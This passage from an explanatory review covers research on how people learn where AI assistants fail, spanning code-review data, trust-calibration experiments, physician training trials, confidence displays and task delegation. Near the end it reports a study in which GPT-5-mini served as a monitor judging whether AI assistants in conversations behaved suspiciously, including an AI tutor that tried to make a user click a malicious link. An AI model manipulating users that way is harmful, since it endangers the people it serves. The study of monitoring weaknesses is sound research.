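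A revert, however, happens only after someone notices a problem, so flaws that neither the author nor the reviewer sees don't show up in these figures. He and colleagues warn that their measures also miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. One possible warning sign in their data is that bug fixes per developer rose to about 2.6 times their earlier level, while all pull requests rose to about 1.8 times. The researchers could not tell whether the additional fixes repaired old mistakes or new ones made with AI.

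Evidence from other organisations is mixed:

- According to *Vibe Coding*, data from 22,000 developers collected by Faros AI, which sells tools for monitoring engineering teams, show bugs per developer and incidents per pull request growing several times faster than individual output. These are a vendor's figures without a control group, so they can't show that AI caused the increase.
- He and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which developers who later extended code written with AI help had no more trouble maintaining it than developers working on other code.
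- *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations. People reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappears after weighting by contributor. A few heavy users of AI may therefore account for much of it.
- *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most open-source pull requests written by a person with AI closed without an explicit review.
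- *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) points the other way on scrutiny, since pull requests from four of the five agents it covers drew more comments on average than those written by people.

Comments and approvals are an imperfect measure of attention. A reviewer may comment several times on a change's style and miss the error in it, or read the change closely and approve it without commenting.

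Developers may also overlook the work and delays that their use of AI creates for colleagues. In He and colleagues' study, the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same author. A developer could be right that AI saved him an hour without knowing that a colleague spent part of an hour checking the result.

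## Can workers learn where an AI assistant fails?

A developer who can't tell how AI affects his speed, or a consultant facing a case like Kleding, could still avoid harm if they knew which tasks to do themselves. Workers mostly have to learn this from experience, by watching an assistant succeed or fail on some tasks and guessing how it will do on others. BCG's second experiment showed that experience doesn't guarantee good guesses. Researchers have studied how people make these guesses, mostly with members of the public, and have tested several ways to protect people who guess wrong.

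### How people generalise from an AI's answers

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked paid participants recruited through the website Prolific to estimate how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. Each participant then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements, using questions from 79 standard tests of language models on subjects from law to logic puzzles.

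For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not revise their estimates, presumably because they saw no connection between the questions. They were more likely to revise after a wrong answer than after a right one, with average chances of 46% and 32%, as estimated by a statistical model that the researchers trained on the judgements.

These inferences can make a better AI less reliable in use. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user may conclude that the second model can do all mathematics. If he gives it equal numbers of arithmetic, single-variable and multivariable questions, it will get a third of them wrong. The first model will make no mistakes, because he trusts it only with arithmetic.

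The researchers then compared people's expectations with the answers of eight real models, of which GPT-4 was the most capable. They scored each question as follows:

score = *y* × *b* + *α* × (1 − *y*) × (1 − *b*)

Here *y* is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 otherwise, and *b* is the probability the person gives to a correct answer. The weight *α* measures how much worse it is to trust a wrong answer than to pass up a right one. A sensible user relies on the model only when its chance of being right is above 50% if *α* = 1, or above 99% if *α* = 99. The table gives average scores for three of the models, on a scale where 1 means perfect expectations.

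| | Mistakes are cheap (*α* = 1) | Mistakes are very costly (*α* = 99) |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B), a small model | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models when the penalty for mistakes was small and worst when it was very large, and Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence. But GPT-4 trailed the other models only slightly when the penalty was very large. With *α* = 99, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong, and the figures imply that people gave every model slightly more than a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly. So GPT-4's failures were about as hard to foresee as a small model's. The beliefs were also the statistical model's estimates of what people would think, because the survey never named a particular AI.

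### Projecting human difficulty onto AI

People also judge an AI by how hard a task would be for a person. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested whether this is a reliable guide, using 414 multiple-choice problems from an international survey of school mathematics. They measured a problem's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of the problems, compared with 67% for the average person, but it was no more likely to fail the problems people found hard than the ones they found easy.

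The researchers paid 222 participants to predict how a randomly chosen person would do on a problem, and 911 to predict how ChatGPT would do. Participants expected both to do worse on harder problems. They expected ChatGPT's performance to decline about half as steeply as people's, but it hardly declined at all. As one of the researchers explains on the podcast Colloquy, people therefore overestimated the AI on easier problems and underestimated it on harder ones. Participants also lowered their expectations more after ChatGPT failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one.

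This habit could explain why people misjudge the AI on a task like the Kleding case. Most of the control group solved it, so it was fairly easy by human standards. A consultant who judged by difficulty would have expected a model that writes good strategy notes to solve it too.

#### Sixty rounds of feedback

Dreyfuss and Raux next tested whether feedback corrects the mistake. Participants decided 60 times whether to give a problem to a person or to the AI, and learned each time whether their choice had succeeded. Half of the problems were easy and half were hard, and a colour showed participants which type each one was. The AI solved both types 66% of the time, while people solved the easy problems 78% of the time and the hard ones 23% of the time. Giving the AI only the hard problems would succeed 72% of the time, compared with 66% for giving it every problem.

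For 59 participants, the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers. The other 58 saw a neutral "black box." At the end, 34% of the first group chose to give the AI every problem and 55% chose the best policy, compared with 15% and 73% of the second group.

The researchers attribute the all-or-nothing choices to a false inference about ability. Someone who sees the AI beat people on hard problems concludes that it is more able, and so must beat them on easy ones too. Presenting the AI as human-like encourages this inference, because it is often correct when applied to people.

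Some participants may have been unlucky. By a rough calculation, someone who tried each option on 15 easy problems would see the AI do as well or better almost 30% of the time, even though people were 12 points better. Luck probably doesn't explain the gap between the two groups, since both faced the same success rates. But the calculation shows how slowly people learn from their own results, even with labelled tasks and immediate feedback, neither of which the consultants and radiologists had.

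#### Learning the wrong lesson from odd mistakes

People who see an AI make mistakes can also come to trust it too little. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents real errors by Dewey, a chatbot for questions about pregnancy and child-rearing. Every answer was useless, but some were odder than others. In the researchers' hypothetical example, a parent asks which car seat to buy. Advice on where to install the seat would be a reasonable misunderstanding, but advice on baby food would not.

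The odder errors lowered parents' expectations by 80% more than the reasonable errors did. Afterwards, 39% of the parents who saw the odder errors chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who saw the reasonable ones. According to Colloquy, Dewey gave helpful answers about 95% of the time. Many parents therefore turned down a good tool because its rare mistakes looked foolish.

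None of these participants took part as professionals, and ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date. People's habits may change more slowly than the models. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people expected an AI's different abilities to be correlated even after seeing evidence that they were not. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people's average predictions of the choices GPT-4o would make for a user were closer to what other people chose than to what GPT-4o chose.

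### When an AI fails on easy tasks

If people expect AI to find the same things hard as they do, errors on easy tasks should do more to discourage them from using it than errors on hard ones. Anthis, Cha and colleagues tested this prediction in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026). They recruited 577 American adults to resemble the population and did not select for any profession.

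Participants watched an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams of increasing or decreasing complexity. Depending on the group, the tool failed on the one, three or five simplest or most complex diagrams. Participants then saw new diagrams and bid for the chance to have the tool draw each one from a prompt they wrote. A correct diagram earned 50 cents. The computer picked a random price, and participants who bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool, so their best strategy was to bid what the chance was worth to them.

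As the researchers expected, people bid less after seeing more errors, averaging 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. But they bid 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 after errors on hard ones, a small gap that could easily be due to chance. Participants lowered their general expectations of AI somewhat more after errors on easy diagrams, though this did not clearly change how much they would pay.

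Bids also fell only slightly for the number of errors. If the tool's record predicted its later success, the chance to use it was worth 45 cents after one error, 35 after three and 25 after five. Participants may have bid less because they doubted their own prompts. But if they thought their prompts would work only 60% of the time, they should have bid about 27, 21 and 15 cents. People seem to have learned from the errors, but less than they should have.

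#### Alignment and clarity

Anthis and colleagues explain the missing effect by separating two features of the jagged frontier. Alignment is how well the frontier matches what the user expected, and clarity is how certain the user is about what the tool can and can't do. Unlike a person, a calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and can't hold a conversation, but people use it confidently because they know what it does. In the experiment, errors on easy diagrams were poorly aligned with expectations, but the pattern was probably as clear as for errors on hard diagrams. If clarity matters more than alignment, people would treat the two kinds of error alike.

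The researchers propose this and suggest testing it with errors that depend on something less obvious, such as unusual characters in a diagram's labels. The proposal also fits the Kleding case, since nothing on the surface of the task suggested that GPT-4 would fail.

Average bids do not show whether participants learned where the tool fails. Someone who noticed that it failed on simple diagrams should have bid less for those than for complex ones, but her average could have matched that of someone who noticed nothing. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely or never read about AI did react to easy errors. After five of them, they bid about nine cents less than people who followed AI news and other material daily or weekly. The researchers had not predicted this, so it needs another test.

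### Training professionals

Training could teach workers where an AI assistant fails faster than experience does. BCG's half-hour prompting course did not help consultants with the Kleding case. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course covering critical evaluation of AI output as well as prompting. Even after this training, physicians who received some flawed advice from GPT-4o put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for those who received only error-free advice.

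The training therefore did not remove the danger. It is unknown whether it reduced the danger, because every physician in the trial had taken the course. In a talk announcement, *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?*, one of the researchers, Qazi (2026), describes the trial's 14-point loss as relative to unassisted physicians, but the comparison group had error-free advice from GPT-4o.

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports another Pakistani trial, which ran from December 2024 to May 2025 with 60 licensed physicians, all trained before they were randomly assigned to groups. Akhtar (2025), *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support*, appears to be the registration of the same trial and specifies at least ten hours of training in using ChatGPT-4o and evaluating its output. Because every participant was trained, the trial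 measures the effect of AI access on trained doctors and can't isolate the effect of training either.

The case for training rests partly on comparisons between trials. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites an earlier trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, and more recent work suggesting larger benefits when doctors also receive AI training. But the trials may also have differed in the model, the cases and the doctors. A direct test would randomly assign half of a group to training and then give everyone advice that is sometimes wrong. BCG did randomise who took its course, but that course was far shorter than the physicians'.

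### Answering before seeing the AI

Some assistants could protect people by making them think before they read the AI's answer, for example by asking them to commit to their own answer first. Researchers call such devices cognitive forcing functions. Asking for an answer first should most help people who would otherwise submit the AI's answer without reading it, since they have to do some of the work. It offers less protection to people who form their own view but then give the AI's advice too much or too little weight.

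The limited evidence from professionals is discouraging. In Pesapane's small study, wrong advice misled breast radiologists almost as often when they gave their own answer before seeing it as when they saw it first.

*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* reports a more favourable result among 185 second-year medical students. After a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations, they ranked possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot and ranked the diagnoses again. Their second rankings were more accurate. But every student answered before seeing the AI's answer, so the exercise can't show whether this was better than seeing it immediately. Improvement on one case is also little evidence of how they would do when the AI is wrong.

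Yang and Ma (2026), in *Capability-Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human–LLM Collaboration*, object that such devices assume people know when a task is beyond their knowledge. This objection applies mainly to optional prompts to reflect. A rule that everyone must answer before seeing the AI's answer works without this self-knowledge, but answering every question unaided takes up much of the time that AI could have saved.

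Yang and Ma propose an assistant that keeps a profile of the user's expertise and gives more warnings outside it. They tested the idea on exam questions with four language models, including GPT-5.5. With a language-technology specialist's profile, the system intervened on one of 30 computing questions and on all 30 medical and legal ones. With a literature professor's profile, it intervened on all 30 computing questions and on none of the 30 humanities questions.

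The test had no users, so it shows only that the warnings follow the profile. The profile also describes what the user knows, not where the AI fails. A consultant working on the Kleding case was in her own field, where the system would rarely give a warning.

### Showing how confident the AI is

An assistant could instead show how likely its answer is to be right, but this is not enough if people don't know how to use the number. CheXpert's probabilities made radiologists perform worse when the probabilities were uncertain.

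*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that gives physicians more guidance. According to the website Syfrah's summary of the trial registration, some physicians see advice from ChatGPT-5.1 with a figure for its general accuracy and a colour-coded confidence signal for each case, while others see only the advice. The 72 participants, all physicians with AI training, each judge six written cases.

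The trial mainly tests whether the signals make physicians less likely to accept wrong recommendations uncritically. But physicians could reject more wrong advice without finding the right diagnosis, and they might also reject more good advice. The signals would protect patients only if diagnoses improved on the cases where the AI was wrong without getting worse on the others.

#### Confidence that does not track accuracy

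Such signals also depend on the AI being less confident when it is wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) checked this for GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, by measuring how often a randomly chosen right answer had a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless signal would score 50%. On a mixed set of 191 questions, the best method scored 81%.

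The researchers also gave GPT-5-mini 306 conversations and asked whether the AI assistant in them was behaving suspiciously. They tried 39 ways of measuring confidence on these conversations, and none scored above about 52%. In one group of conversations, GPT-5-mini was highly confident but right only 59% of the time. A colour code based on its confidence would often have shown green beside a wrong answer. Confidence displays may therefore work on ordinary questions but fail on the tasks where workers most need a warning.

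### Showing reasons and alternatives

*LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* describes a study in which physicians diagnosed radiology cases with help from GPT-4. Compared with the control group, their accuracy was 2.5 percentage points higher when GPT-4 gave a list of possible diagnoses and 5 points higher when it gave a standard answer, though chance could explain either gain. Accuracy was about 12 points higher when GPT-4 gave step-by-step reasoning. These figures combine all the cases, so they may hide losses where GPT-4 was wrong. Such explanations can also make a mistake more convincing, as GPT-4's replies to the BCG consultants suggest.

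Xu and colleagues did separate the cases where the AI was right from those where it was wrong. They recruited fact checkers with experience of evaluating AI through Prolific, and describe them as lay raters. Most of the questions did not concern any profession. The researchers picked the questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident. Some participants answered them without AI help, and others first saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation.

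In another group, GPT-5-mini split each question into smaller ones, averaging about nine, and answered those it was confident about. Participants had to answer the rest, about a fifth of the total, and GPT-5-mini combined everything into a final answer. The table shows the share of correct answers on 122 questions.

| | GPT-5-mini was right (46 questions) | GPT-5-mini was wrong (76 questions) |
|---|---|---|
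| No assistance | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| Two most likely answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Subtask delegation | 35.8% | 20.5% |

Seeing two answers raised accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right. When the model was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to over-reliance, because participants adopted a suggestion 61% of the time even when the model's main answer was wrong. Those who adopted one were right 22% of the time, compared with 29% for those who rejected the suggestions.

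That is weak evidence of harm, because participants did no worse than people without help on the questions the model got wrong. By a rough calculation, the 12-point difference between the two gains has a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to 26 points, so it is uncertain whether the gains differ at all. Accuracy also had little room to fall, since unaided people were right only 19% of the time on the questions GPT-5-mini got wrong, whereas 84% of the control group solved the Kleding case.

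The suggestions seem to have misled people on 15 of the 191 low-confidence questions. Neither suggestion was correct on these questions, and most people without help answered correctly, but most of those who saw the suggestions were wrong. Many of the questions were tedious, such as long logical expressions, or matters of taste, such as which caption was funnier. A majority among about three people can change by chance, so 15 may overstate the number of questions on which people were misled. On 18 other questions, the majority was right although both suggestions were wrong.

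Xu and colleagues suggest that the help works when it makes an answer easier to check. For example, a reader who has a suggested answer knows what to look for in a long story. When checking an answer takes more effort than accepting it, people tend to accept it.

### Splitting the work

Subtask delegation did not show the same asymmetry, but it did not improve accuracy either. Accuracy was 7.7 points lower than without assistance when GPT-5-mini was right and 1.2 points higher when it was wrong, and both differences could be due to chance. Across all 122 questions, people who delegated subtasks would have answered about 26% correctly, compared with 28% for people without help.

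The researchers suggest that delegation carries less risk of over-reliance because people answer the smaller questions without seeing the model's answers. But they also describe a screen that shows participants the AI's proposed answer to each of these questions. If participants did see those answers, the absence of an asymmetry needs another explanation. One possibility is that GPT-5-mini wrote the final answer, so people had less influence over the result.

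Delegation raised accuracy by 10 points on questions that required looking up and combining several facts, and by 25 points on questions about long stories. But participants answered almost none of the smaller questions about the stories, so the 25-point gain came mainly from how the model had divided up the problem. On graduate-level science questions, delegation lowered accuracy from 50% to 8%, or one of 12 questions right.

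Delegation failed on every question about suspicious conversations. In one conversation, an AI tutor discussing gardening tried to make a user click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini divided the conversation into ten questions about topics such as weeds and groundcover plants, and none was about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. Splitting a task protects people only if they see the part the AI gets wrong. Someone who delegated the Kleding case this way might have received ten sensible questions about the spreadsheet and none that exposed the AI's error.

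Xu and colleagues also tried assigning each question entirely to either the person or the AI, as Agarwal and colleagues proposed for X-rays. Choosing by confidence raised accuracy from 68.9% for GPT-5-mini alone to 69.3%, but the study was far too small to distinguish that gain from chance. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even perfect choices would have raised accuracy by about nine points. The researchers note that experts might do much better than these participants.

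A few of GPT-5-mini's failures did follow a pattern that a worker could learn. Among questions that people could research online, all 12 that people got right and the model got wrong needed only one simple search, such as finding an actor's oldest film. The model did better on questions that linked several facts. But the researchers found this pattern by reading questions whose answers they already knew. The pattern also seems to depend on the model having answered from memory while people could use the web, so workers who learned it would have to relearn where the assistant fails once it could search.
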